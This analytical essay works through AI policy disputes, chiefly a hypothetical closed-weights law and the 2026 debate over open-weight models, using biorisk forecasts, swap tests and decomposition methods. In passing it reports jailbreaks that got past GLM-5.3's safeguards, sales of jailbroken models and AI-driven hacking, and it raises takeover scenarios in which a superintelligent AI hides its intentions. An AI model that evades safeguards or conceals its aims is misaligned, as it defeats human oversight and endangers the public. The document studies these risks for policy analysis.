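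The participants forecast the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000 people. They then repeated the forecast for thirteen scenarios in which AI had gained some specified capability. One was that AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about solving problems that come up in virology experiments. For scenarios in which AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus, the participants also forecast the risk with protective measures in place. The median expert's answers included these:

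| Supposed AI capability | Supposed measures | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| None specified | None specified | 0.3% |
| Matches the top virology team | None specified | 1.5% |
| Enables 50% of non-experts to make influenza | None specified | 1.25% |
| Enables 50% of non-experts to make influenza | Closed weights, jailbreak safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% |

The superforecasters also expected such capabilities to raise the risk, by similar amounts.

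The effect of the measures is the difference between the last two rows, −0.85 percentage points for the year. TIME mentions the 0.4% but not the 1.25%, so its readers might subtract 0.4% from the 1.5%, which belongs to a different scenario, and get a slightly larger effect. The −0.85 is itself approximate because it is the difference between two group medians, and the median of the experts' individual differences could be larger or smaller.

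### Separating closed weights from the other measures

The last row combines three requirements. Companies would have to keep the weights of frontier models closed and have safeguards against jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into giving answers its developer tried to block. Major economies would also require companies that make custom DNA and other nucleic acids to check their customers and the sequences they order. The 0.4% is therefore not an estimate of what a closed-weights law would do by itself.

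We also can't divide the 0.85 points by three, because the effect of each measure depends on the others. Keeping a model's weights closed achieves little if the model will answer any question over the internet. Safeguards do little if attackers can switch to a model without them. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found the strongest guardrails in a handful of highly capable closed models, but warned that those guardrails offer little practical security if there are capable open models that don't refuse.

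An expert could separate the measures' effects by giving a forecast for each combination. Suppose one puts the risk at 1.25% with no measures, 0.9% with closed weights and safeguards, 0.6% with DNA screening alone, and 0.4% with all three (the two middle figures are invented). Closed weights and safeguards together lower the risk by 0.35 percentage points without screening, but by only 0.2 with it. To evaluate a US law, the expert would need to know which case is closer to reality. The Belfer Center report notes that US screening rules do not bind the whole private market, so the real situation is somewhere in between. To isolate the effect of closing the weights, the expert could give two more forecasts, both with safeguards on the companies' own services but only one with closed weights.

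The expert would then have to allow for the chance that AI never reaches the assumed capability. If closing the weights has a 0.2-point effect once half of non-experts can make influenza, and there is a 10% chance of that by 2028, this scenario contributes only 0.02 points to the forecast effect for the year. Other scenarios would add to that total.

### Which capabilities AI has reached

AI met the virology test condition soon after the survey. In April 2025 SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top virologists. The median participant had not expected this until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI has probably also met another condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

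Nobody has shown that AI enables 10% of non-experts to make influenza virus, let alone 50%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the most relevant trial, run by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and mid-2025 AI models, and gave them eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks. All three were completed by 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Forecasters had expected 27% with AI and 12% without. The trial is weak evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026, but it shows that a model can score excellently on tests without making novices competent in a laboratory.

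Before they saw these results, 77 experts and superforecasters also estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among the 65 who answered again afterwards. Both figures are well below what the earlier study would suggest. Its experts had said the risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, which it had already done by the time of the new survey. The new estimates were lower even though the question covered a slightly broader event. The two panels were different, and some of the second may not have known about the virology result. But people may also overestimate how much they would change their minds if a condition came true. TIME reported that the institute planned to survey the original experts again, which would be a better test.

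The panelists' first forecasts also varied widely, with the middle half running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. That range narrowed considerably after the panelists saw the trial results and one another's answers.

### Building a forecast from its parts

When forecasts differ this much, it helps to break them into parts. Righetti (2025) does this in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* for epidemics caused by individuals or very small groups. He estimates how many people could make a dangerous virus without being stopped, what share of them would try in a given year, and how often an attempt would start an epidemic. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.15% a year. He then changes only the parts he expects AI to affect. If AI could coach people through laboratory work and planning, the number able to make a virus without being stopped would rise from about 89,000 to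 981,000, and more of them might be tempted to try. With no further safeguards, the risk would rise to about 1.0% a year.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates. Their medians were 0.1% without the AI capabilities and 0.6% with them, so they expected AI to add about 0.5 percentage points a year, while Righetti expected 0.85. Some reviewers' ranges for the same factor didn't overlap. Righetti finds it especially hard to estimate what share of people would try, because there have been so few cases.

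People who disagree in this way can still agree on the direction of an effect. If the share who would try is ten times higher than Righetti thinks, both of his forecasts are ten times too low, and so is the difference between them, but AI still raises the risk. The size of an effect matters, though, when a policy also makes some other outcome more likely, as Ana and Ben both think the closed-weights law would.

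### Ana's and Ben's forecasts

These are their forecasts for the state of the world in 2050, in percent, with the changes in percentage points:

| End state | Ana: without the law | Ana: with it | Ana: change | Ben: without the law | Ben: with it | Ben: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse disaster | 4.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| Takeover | 8.0 | 7.8 | −0.2 | 8.0 | 7.9 | −0.1 |
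| Permanent concentration | 3.0 | 3.5 | +0.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 | +1.5 |
| Early benefits | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 |
| None of these | 65.0 | 65.7 | +0.7 | 65.0 | 63.9 | −1.1 |

The probabilities in each column add up to 100 and the changes add up to zero, which is a check for mistakes. Ana and Ben both put P(doom), the sum of the first three rows, at 15% without the law. Ana thinks the law would lower it to 14.3%, while Ben thinks the law would raise it to 16.1%.

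Ben expects a smaller effect on misuse mainly because he thinks attackers would use foreign models instead. Both think the law would make takeover slightly less likely, since fewer people could strip the safeguards from a powerful model and set it running where nobody could shut it down. They disagree most about concentration. Ben thinks a few companies would end up controlling all the best models, and that a government could then take over those companies. Ana thinks competition among the companies would prevent most of that.

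Ben also considers permanent concentration much worse than Ana does, and people may overestimate the probability of whatever they dread most. To check for this, he asks himself whether he would still say +1.5 points if the regime were one he could easily live with, and decides that he would.

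## Exchanging values and forecasts to find the source of a disagreement

Ana supports the closed-weights law and Ben opposes it. With their values and forecasts written down, each of them can calculate the law's net value, multiplying forecast by value for each outcome:

| End state | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse disaster | −1.0 × −10 = +10 | −0.3 × −10 = +3 |
| Takeover | −0.2 × −100 = +20 | −0.1 × −100 = +10 |
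| Permanent concentration | +0.5 × −20 = −10 | +1.5 × −90 = −135 |
| Total | +20 | −122 |

The other two end states on their list add nothing to either total. Because the changes are in percentage points, the totals are a hundred times larger than they would be with probabilities written as fractions, but their signs are the same. Ana's +20 means she thinks the law is as good as one that did nothing except lower the chance of takeover by 0.2 points. Ben thinks it is as bad as one that did nothing except raise that chance by 1.22 points.

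### The swap test

In the swap test, Ana and Ben recompute their totals with each other's values or each other's forecasts. This gives four totals:

| | Ana's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's forecasts | +20 | −15 |
| Ben's forecasts | −17 | −122 |

If Ana kept her forecasts but thought permanent concentration was as bad as Ben does, her total would be 10 + 20 − 45 = −15. If she kept her values but adopted Ben's forecasts, it would be 3 + 10 − 30 = −17. Either change alone would make her oppose the law. Ben's total would stay negative if he changed only his values or only his forecasts, so he would support the law only if he changed both.

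Ben therefore has to win only one argument, while Ana has to win two. If a very good study of the law's effects confirmed Ben's forecasts, they would both oppose the law. If it confirmed Ana's, they would still disagree, at +20 and −15, because of their values.

They can also swap one forecast at a time. If Ana adopted only Ben's forecasts for misuse and takeover, her total would fall to +3. If she adopted only his forecast for concentration, it would fall to zero. That forecast is therefore a crux for her, meaning a question whose answer would substantially change her view, and they should discuss it before they discuss pathogens.

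The economist William Nordhaus used a similar test on a real dispute. In 2006 the Stern Review, a report for the British government on climate change, put the cost of carbon emissions at $311 per ton of carbon, while Nordhaus's model gave an optimal carbon price of $17.12. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), Nordhaus suspected that the main cause was the social discount rate, which sets how much less the welfare of later generations counts with each passing year. His rate started at 3% a year and the Review's was 0.1%. When he put the Review's rate into his model and changed nothing else, the price rose to $159. He couldn't explain the remaining difference because the two models differed in too many ways. He also did only half of the test, since he never ran the Review's model with his own rate.

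Another run of Nordhaus's model shows that swapping a single value can mislead. The model also contains a number for how quickly extra consumption loses its worth as people get richer. When Nordhaus combined the Review's discount rate with a higher setting for this second number, the price fell back to $19.55. His first swap captured the Review's values only because both sides had used the same setting. Ana and Ben avoid this problem by exchanging all their values.

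### Break-even values

The swap test shows whether a verdict changes, but not how close it is to changing. To measure that, Ana and Ben need a break-even value, the outcome value that makes the total zero when the forecasts are held fixed. British officials apply the same idea to public spending and call it a "switching value". HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works through a project with benefits worth £3.54 million and running costs of £0.958 million. The project stops being worthwhile if the initial investment exceeds the difference, £2.582 million, which is 29% more than the planned £2 million.

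By Ana's forecasts, the law gains 30 from less misuse and a lower risk of takeover, but raises the chance of permanent concentration by 0.5 points. It breaks even if concentration has a value of −60 (30 ÷ 0.5). By Ben's forecasts, the law gains only 13 and raises that chance by 1.5 points, so it breaks even at about −8.7.

Anyone who accepts Ben's forecasts should oppose the law if they think permanent concentration is more than about 9% as bad as takeover. Almost any serious concern about concentration is enough, and Ana's value of −20 is more than enough. Anyone who accepts Ana's forecasts should oppose the law only if they think concentration is more than 60% as bad as takeover, as Ben does but Ana doesn't.

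Break-even values also show how precise the answers need to be. Ana might have said −25 instead of −20 on another day, but her verdict would stay the same for any value down to −60. Ben's −90 could be far off and he would still oppose the law, given his own forecasts.

The same calculation works for forecasts. With everything else fixed, Ana would turn against the law if she thought it raised the chance of concentration by more than 1.5 points. Ben would support it only if he thought it raised the chance by less than about 0.14 points, a tenth of his present estimate.

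*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) calculates a break-even probability for AI as a whole. In one of its models, AI raises consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The highest acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable. It is 35% if each doubling of consumption adds about as much well-being as the last, and 4.9% or 1.9% under two assumptions that make this value fall faster.

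So two people who both put the risk at 10% could disagree about using AI only because their values differ. If both put it at 1%, or both at 40%, the same difference in values would not lead them to disagree. The cutoffs rise if AI lengthens lives as well as increasing consumption. When Jones assumes that AI halves the death rate, the cutoffs are 57%, 29% and 26.5%, so all of these people would use AI at a risk of 10%.

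### Four possible diagnoses

When two people reach opposite verdicts, the signs in the swap table can form four patterns. Ana and Ben could have produced any of them with their present forecasts, if they had given permanent concentration different values:

| Ana's and Ben's values for concentration | Ana's total | Ana's forecasts, Ben's values | Ben's forecasts, Ana's values | Ben's total | What would reverse Ana's verdict |
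|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 and −50 | +20 | +5 | −17 | −62 | Ben's forecasts |
| −5 and −90 | +27.5 | −15 | +5.5 | −122 | Ben's values |
| −20 and −90 | +20 | −15 | −17 | −122 | Either |
| −5 and −50 | +27.5 | +5 | +5.5 | −62 | Only both together |

The first row shows a forecast disagreement. Ana and Ben have different values, but neither would change sides if they swapped them, so debating how bad a dictatorship would be won't settle their dispute over this law. The second row shows a value disagreement. No study of the law's effects would resolve it if the findings fell between their two forecasts.

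In the third row, which is their actual situation, either of Ben's inputs is enough to reject the law. In the last row the roles are reversed, so Ben would change sides if he adopted either of Ana's inputs, and Ana would change sides only if she adopted both of his.

A diagnosis applies to one policy compared with one alternative. If Ana and Ben compared the law with mandatory safety testing rather than with current policy, all their forecasts would change, and the diagnosis might change too.

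### How much of the gap comes from values?

Ana and Ben are 142 apart, and it is natural to ask how much of that comes from values and how much from forecasts. Demographers have long had a method for questions of this form. As Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, explain, the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published it in 1955 to compare rates in two populations. One population may have a higher death rate because more of its people are old, because people of a given age die more often, or both. Her method multiplies each difference in one factor by the average of the other factor. For a policy dispute, this gives:

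Gap from forecasts = Σ (difference in Δpᵢ) × (average of vᵢ)

Gap from values = Σ (difference in vᵢ) × (average of Δpᵢ)

Differences in forecasts account for 72 of the total gap of 142, with 7 from misuse, 10 from takeover and 55 from concentration. For concentration, the two forecasts are 1 point apart and the average value is −55. The remaining 70 comes from differences in values. Ana and Ben have different values only for concentration, where their values are 70 apart and the average forecast is +1.0 points.

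*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) derives the same formula from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The rule averages over the possible orders of change. If Ana adopts Ben's forecasts first, her total falls by 37. If she adopts his values first, his forecasts then lower it by 107. The average drop is 72. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, recommend this approach because the parts always add up to the whole and don't depend on the order.

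The symmetric split is less informative than it looks. Replacing only Ana's forecasts with Ben's would lower her total by 37, and replacing only her values with his would lower it by 35. The other 70, almost half of the gap, arises only because Ben differs on both. He expects more concentration than Ana and thinks it worse, so the two differences multiply. The symmetric split assigns half of this joint effect to forecasts and half to values, and *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) notes that it therefore can't show the joint effect separately. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) warns that other methods, which assign the whole joint effect to one factor, can lead to quite different results. Here, forecasts would account for 26% of the gap if the joint effect were assigned to values, and 75% if it were assigned to forecasts.

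### Why the percentages depend on the scale

About 51% of the gap comes from forecasts under the symmetric split, but that figure depends on scoring takeover at −100 for both people. The gambles showed only how bad each person considers each outcome relative to the others, not whether Ana considers takeover as bad as Ben does in absolute terms.

Ana and Ben could just as well have fixed permanent concentration at −100. To keep her ratios the same, Ana would multiply all her values by five, so that takeover became −500 and the misuse disaster −50. Ben would multiply his by about 1.11, giving −111 and −11. The swap table would then be:

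| | Ana's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's forecasts | +100 | −16.7 |
| Ben's forecasts | −85 | −135.6 |

The gap is now about 235.6. Under the symmetric split, forecasts account for 151.9 of it, or about 64.5%. That share has risen although neither person has changed their mind about anything.

Every sign is the same as before, because multiplying all of a person's values by a positive number can't turn a gain into a loss. The break-even values also stay the same when written as ratios. By Ana's forecasts, the law still does more harm than good if concentration is more than 60% as bad as takeover. If Ana and Ben had multiplied their values by the same number, the percentages would have stayed the same too. But their answers give them no reason to use the same number.

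The choice of scale also matters in the climate dispute. In dollars, Nordhaus's swap closed a little under half of the gap between $17.12 and $311. In proportional terms, it closed most of the gap, because it raised the price about ninefold, and the price would then have had only to double to match the Review's.

Percentages can also mislead when one of the contributions is negative, as Audoly and colleagues point out. Suppose Ben minded concentration less than Ana did, and valued it at −10, but kept his forecasts. He would still oppose the law, at −2, and the gap between them would be 22. The split would attribute 32 to forecasts and −10 to values, because the difference in their values narrows the gap created by their forecasts. Forecasts would then account for 145% of the disagreement.

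Ana and Ben should therefore rely on the signs and the break-even values. A claim like "sixty percent of this dispute is about values" can be factual only if there is a way to compare the strength of two people's concerns directly, and the standard gamble doesn't provide one.

### When the numbers match and the verdicts don't

Sometimes a disagreement remains after the swap. Suppose a third person, Carla, accepts all of Ana's values and forecasts. Her total is also +20, but she opposes the law.

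The list may be missing an outcome Carla cares about. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post by wolajacy (2026), argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, and that a pause now might well mean it is never developed. Ana and Ben's list has no row for a future without superintelligence. Unless that future ended in one of the disasters, they would file it under "none of these" or "early benefits". Someone who considers it a terrible loss would have to split those rows before the total could represent their view. To check for a missing outcome, Ana can ask Carla to describe the future she fears most if the law passes, then look for it on the list.

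The outcomes may also leave out who bears the losses. In the model of *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), AI's total gains exceed its total losses, but households may lose income to AI and can't insure themselves by buying shares in the companies that profit. A household that is risk-averse enough then prefers to stop AI development, even at some cost to itself. If households can buy those shares and stopping AI costs little, they no longer want to stop it. Someone who can't insure against such losses might agree with every estimate of the total and still object to their own part of it.

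### Different attitudes to risk

Carla might also combine the numbers by a rule other than expected utility. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She is sure to see 49 at one reserve and has an even chance of seeing 100 or none at another. The second reserve has the higher expected utility, by 50 to 49, but it seems quite rational for her to choose the first.

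Pettigrew uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that allows for such choices by giving extra weight to an option's worse outcomes. In one version, Sheila raises her chance of the better outcome to the power 1.5, so that 50% counts as about 35%, and the second reserve is worth only about 35 species to her. Pettigrew applies the theory to humanity's future with invented numbers, in which a long happy future is a hundred times as likely as a long miserable one. Under expected utility, preventing extinction is the better choice. Under Buchak's theory, anyone slightly more risk-averse than this version of Sheila should hasten extinction, because survival also makes the miserable future more likely. Many readers will conclude that something in the assumptions is wrong, and Pettigrew doesn't say what they should conclude. But the example shows that changing the decision rule can reverse a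 verdict while every value and probability stays the same.

It is not obvious whether to call a difference in attitudes to risk a difference in values. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply to Pettigrew, explains that Buchak regards a person's attitude to risk as their own judgment about how to pursue their goals. In another of Pettigrew's examples, eight climbers roped together agree on how much they want the summit, how bad an injury would be and how likely they are to fall, but five want to go on and three want to turn back.

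To find out whether they differ in this way, Ana and Carla could consider a choice between saving 49 million lives for certain and an even chance of saving 100 million or none. If both count every life equally but only Ana takes the gamble, they have different attitudes to risk. This difference still wouldn't explain why Carla opposes the law, because by Ana's forecasts the law makes takeover, the worst outcome on the list, less likely. With Pettigrew's formula, no degree of risk aversion makes Ana's total negative.

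In *Some “meta-cruxes” for AI x-risk debates*, a doctoral researcher suspects that many people who want to take AI risk more seriously are risk-averse and that many who want to develop AI at full speed are risk-seeking. The researcher formed this impression from reading the literature and did not measure it. The post's other proposed sources of disagreement, such as how far to defer to experts and whether to trust abstract arguments without direct evidence, mostly affect people's forecasts, so their effects should already appear in the swap test.

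People may also disagree about what to do when nobody trusts the forecasts. According to the Cosmos Institute, the dispute over regulating AI in advance is really about how to reason under radical uncertainty. Some people want precautions against harms that can't be undone. Others, such as the policy writer Dean Ball and the economist Tyler Cowen, would rather have society respond to specific harms as they arise, since rules based on bad predictions are hard to remove. Carla may give the same best guesses as Ana but refuse to base a law on them. If her reason is that Congress would never repeal a bad law, that is a forecast she can add to the others. If she thinks governments shouldn't act on guesses like these at all, she is rejecting the procedure.

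### Moral constraints and political strategy

Carla may also think the law is wrong whatever it achieves, perhaps because governments have no right to stop people publishing their own work. Ana can find out by asking whether Carla would still object if the law were certain to prevent a takeover. If Carla would accept the law for a large enough benefit, she can treat what she objects to as a harm and add it to the sum. The law would cause that harm for certain, a change of 100 points, so any value below −0.2 would outweigh the +20. If no benefit would make her accept the law, she can't express her objection as a number.

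People often attribute such constraints to their opponents, sometimes unfairly. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, criticizes the view that AI companies worried about the danger have a moral duty to stop on their own, even if they expect the race to continue without them. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks this is the weakest version of the proposal and defends a conditional pause, in which a company stops first but resumes training if others don't follow. Whether that would work depends on how rivals would react, which is a forecasting question. Ana should check that she and Carla are judging the same policy before concluding that Carla holds an absolute principle.

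Finally, Carla may agree that the law would help but oppose campaigning for it. Alexander thinks a global pause offers the best chance of survival, but objects to giving up a workable fallback for a tiny increase in the chance of a pause. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, disagrees with people who see the public as a wild force that it would be rash to awaken. These disputes are about what a campaign would cause. Carla may fear, for example, that a fight over open weights would use up the support needed for mandatory safety testing. She and Ana can then treat "campaign for the law" as a policy separate from the law itself, compare it with "campaign for testing", and make new forecasts for both.

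## The dispute over open-weight models

Few people in the real dispute over open weights are asking for a law as strict as the one Ana and Ben considered. The dispute intensified in July 2026 after the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of copying American models.

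### What each side wants

Microsoft's open letter of July 24 asks Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, expand access to computing power for startups and researchers, and invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counts 235 signatories. Anthropic is the most prominent company that did not sign.

In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei agrees with the signers that open models widen access and give customers more control. He wants the US to keep powerful chips out of China and to stop large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. He does not say what should happen to an open model that fails the mandatory safety tests he favors. If its developer had to withhold it, testing could in practice prevent the release of the most capable open models. In *Open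 Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August, the blogger Scott Alexander noticed a similar ambiguity. Anthropic supports open models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

In November the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese open models. The chairs fear that American companies will come to depend on these models, as small phone carriers came to depend on cheap equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace that equipment. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's twelve recommendations. One would bar Chinese models from federal contract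 work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and another would have the US build its own open-weight models.

Congress could do most of this at once. It could fund American open models, test the most capable ones and keep Chinese models out of federal contracts. Some of the apparent disagreement arises because each side is judging a different policy.

### Values and forecasts in their claims

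Most of the main claims combine a forecast with a value:

| Claim | Forecast | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Signers: open models keep AI's gains out of "a few hands" | Restrictions would weaken competition | Concentrated wealth and power are bad |
| Signers: defenders need models as capable as the attackers' | Open models help defenders at least as much as attackers | Little that anyone disputes |
| Amodei: an authoritarian government could use AI to gain permanent military superiority | Chip controls would do more to prevent this than a ban on open weights | This would be a terrible outcome |
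| House chairs: American companies are becoming dependent on Chinese models | Removing the models later would take years | Dependence on Beijing is worse than paying more for American models |

These documents state their forecasts more explicitly than their values. None of them compares how bad different outcomes would be. Even Amodei's ranking of authoritarian AI above misuse could reflect a forecast as much as a value.

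### Alexander's case for waiting

Alexander explains more of his reasoning in his essay. He is neutral about open weights. He doubts they are sustainable in the long run, but would rather let that become clear than spend effort on a ban now.

He thinks open weights could make the difference between living as free yeomen (small farmers who owned their land) and as "corporate serfs". This contrast expresses a value, since he cares whether people own the AI they depend on or use it on a company's terms. His belief that open weights are the easiest route to ownership is a forecast. He says there are other routes, but fewer and harder ones.

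The rest of his case depends mainly on three forecasts:

- Open models will stay about six months behind closed ones. If companies learned to make their closed models safe, they would have six months to prepare for a dangerous open one.
- Governments neglect a threat until a first small disaster and then react strongly. Once criminals have done billions of dollars of damage with open models, people will panic and ban them.
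- Most bioterrorists are incompetent. On Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks by non-state groups and individuals, the median number of deaths is zero. AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so an early attack will kill few people and still prompt a ban.

His advice to save political capital is a matter of strategy. He expects a campaign for a ban to fail and to use up goodwill that safety advocates will need to address the risk of AI takeover. He would push for action in advance only when waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. Takeover could be such a case, because a superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was ready, so there might be no small disaster to learn from.

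### Changing one premise at a time

Alexander gives no outcome values, so we can't run a full swap test on his essay. But we can change one premise, keep the others and ask whether he should then support restrictions:

| Alexander's premise | Changed premise | Should he support restrictions? |
|---|---|---|
| It matters that people own their AI | It doesn't matter | No, because a campaign would still fail |
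| Open models are six months behind | There is no gap | Only if closed models were safe |
| A small disaster will come before a large one | The first disaster will be large | Yes |
| A ban after the first disaster would be in time | It would be too late | Yes |
| Bioterrorists are incompetent | AI makes them competent | Only if this happens too fast for a small disaster to come first |
| A campaign now would fail | It would succeed at little cost | It depends on how much he values ownership |

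The size of the lag matters less than one might expect. Alexander thinks nobody knows how to align AI yet, so open models aren't making a safe situation dangerous. His estimate has also held up fairly well. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3, a newer model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

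The House chairs write that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month gap in cybersecurity. Yet in their own example, GLM-5.3 matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview about five months later, which is still close to six. But Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, and a constant lag is less reassuring when the models at the frontier are more dangerous. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are.

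Alexander's position depends on the forecast that a small disaster will come first, and he gives the best objection to it himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack before AI can make one far deadlier. Suppose AI takes a year to go from doubling an attack's deadliness to multiplying it by a thousand. If attempts come at random, on average once every two years, the chance of no attempt in that year is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. With an average of two attempts a year, it is e^(−2), or about 14%. But if AI made the same progress in three months, even two attempts a year would leave a 61% chance of no warning.

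Alexander replies that AI will probably make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone will be enough to alarm governments. The first claim is a forecast of how many people will try, a number Righetti found especially hard to estimate. The second assumes that a government alarmed by hacking would also restrict models that are dangerous in biology.

In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Schneier gives a reason to doubt that future attackers will be as incompetent as past ones. Many virus researchers know how to make a bioweapon, but he thinks the long training that gives them the skill also instills a moral code. AI could give people the ability without the training. So far the laboratory evidence weakly favors Alexander, because models from mid-2025 did not help the novices in Active Site's trial.

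Alexander does not discuss whether a ban after the first disaster would come in time. According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's closed models in June 2026, and Anthropic responded by suspending access for everyone. Nobody can suspend access to published weights. A ban after an anthrax attack might stop new releases, but the model the attacker used would still be on thousands of computers. Waiting is therefore safe only if the models published by then can't help someone carry out a much worse attack and China stops publishing more capable ones. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Beijing supports open weights as a hedge against American chip controls but may introduce tiered rules for them.

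### The attacks of autumn 2026

There is now more evidence about the misuse of open models for hacking. In September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September. According to Martin's (2026) summary of the NCSC's account, in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attackers are using software that lets AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. The software was built for organizations to test their own defenses. Attackers combine it with cheap open models, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers.

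As an example, the House chairs cite break-ins in late September and early October at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly carried out with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Such models cost little to run. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with a leading closed model and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's.

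Open models also have weak safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but outside testers also found the model unusually capable. The security firm Irregular had it attempt 13 complex attacks, and it completed three of them at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though the leading models still do better.

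This evidence should raise forecasts of how much hacking people will do with open models, and raise forecasts of a large disaster by less. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. That could change. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models have solved AISI's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, one might do the same by about mid-2027.

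The attacks are also relevant to the signers' forecast that open models help defenders at least as much as attackers. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to favor attackers in the short term because autonomous defenses aren't yet mature enough to rely on. He is talking about AI in general, so his view counts against the signers only if restricting open models would weaken attackers more than defenders. If good security practice stops nearly all current attacks, most victims needed that more than a powerful model.

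None of this is strong evidence about biology, where Amodei expects attackers to have the greatest advantage. The trends in hacking could continue for years without showing whether he is right.

The autumn's events are also an early test of Alexander's forecast about governments. The House chairs responded to the Korean attacks and the other risks by proposing limits on Chinese models and support for American open ones. Congress was already moving that way before most of the attacks. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. Alexander may still be right, since he expected a panic only after damage in the billions. But a frightened government might ban foreign models and leave American open models alone, even if the American ones were just as dangerous.

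### Harm compared with what?

To forecast the effect of restrictions, we also need to know what attackers would do without open models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) use "marginal risk" to mean the risk that open models add to what already exists from closed models or older technology. An estimate of marginal risk is a forecast of the effect of releasing a model instead of withholding it.

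Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the steps. An analyst specifies the threat, then examines the risk and the defenses that would exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, assesses how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier research on risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found too little evidence to estimate the marginal risk. They also found that some disagreements arose because studies had covered different steps and made different assumptions.

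Their finding describes the models of early 2024, but the method still helps in interpreting the NCSC's account. If criminals could no longer get capable open models, some would buy access from illegal resellers instead. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets sell jailbroken models and hacking services. To use invented numbers, if criminals used open models in 60 of 100 attacks but would have carried out 45 of those 60 by other means, open models added only 15 attacks. But companies can cut off resellers when they find them, which would make the alternatives less reliable and the marginal risk of open models higher.

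Applying the method to one model at a time can mislead. Suppose five companies are each about to publish an equally dangerous model. Each model adds almost no danger, because attackers could use one of the other four instead. But a rule that bound all five companies could prevent all of the danger.

An American law against publishing weights may currently prevent few attacks, because the strongest open models are Chinese. Amodei points out that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do even less to prevent misuse. Testing would do much more to prevent it if China took part. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because they endanger China too.

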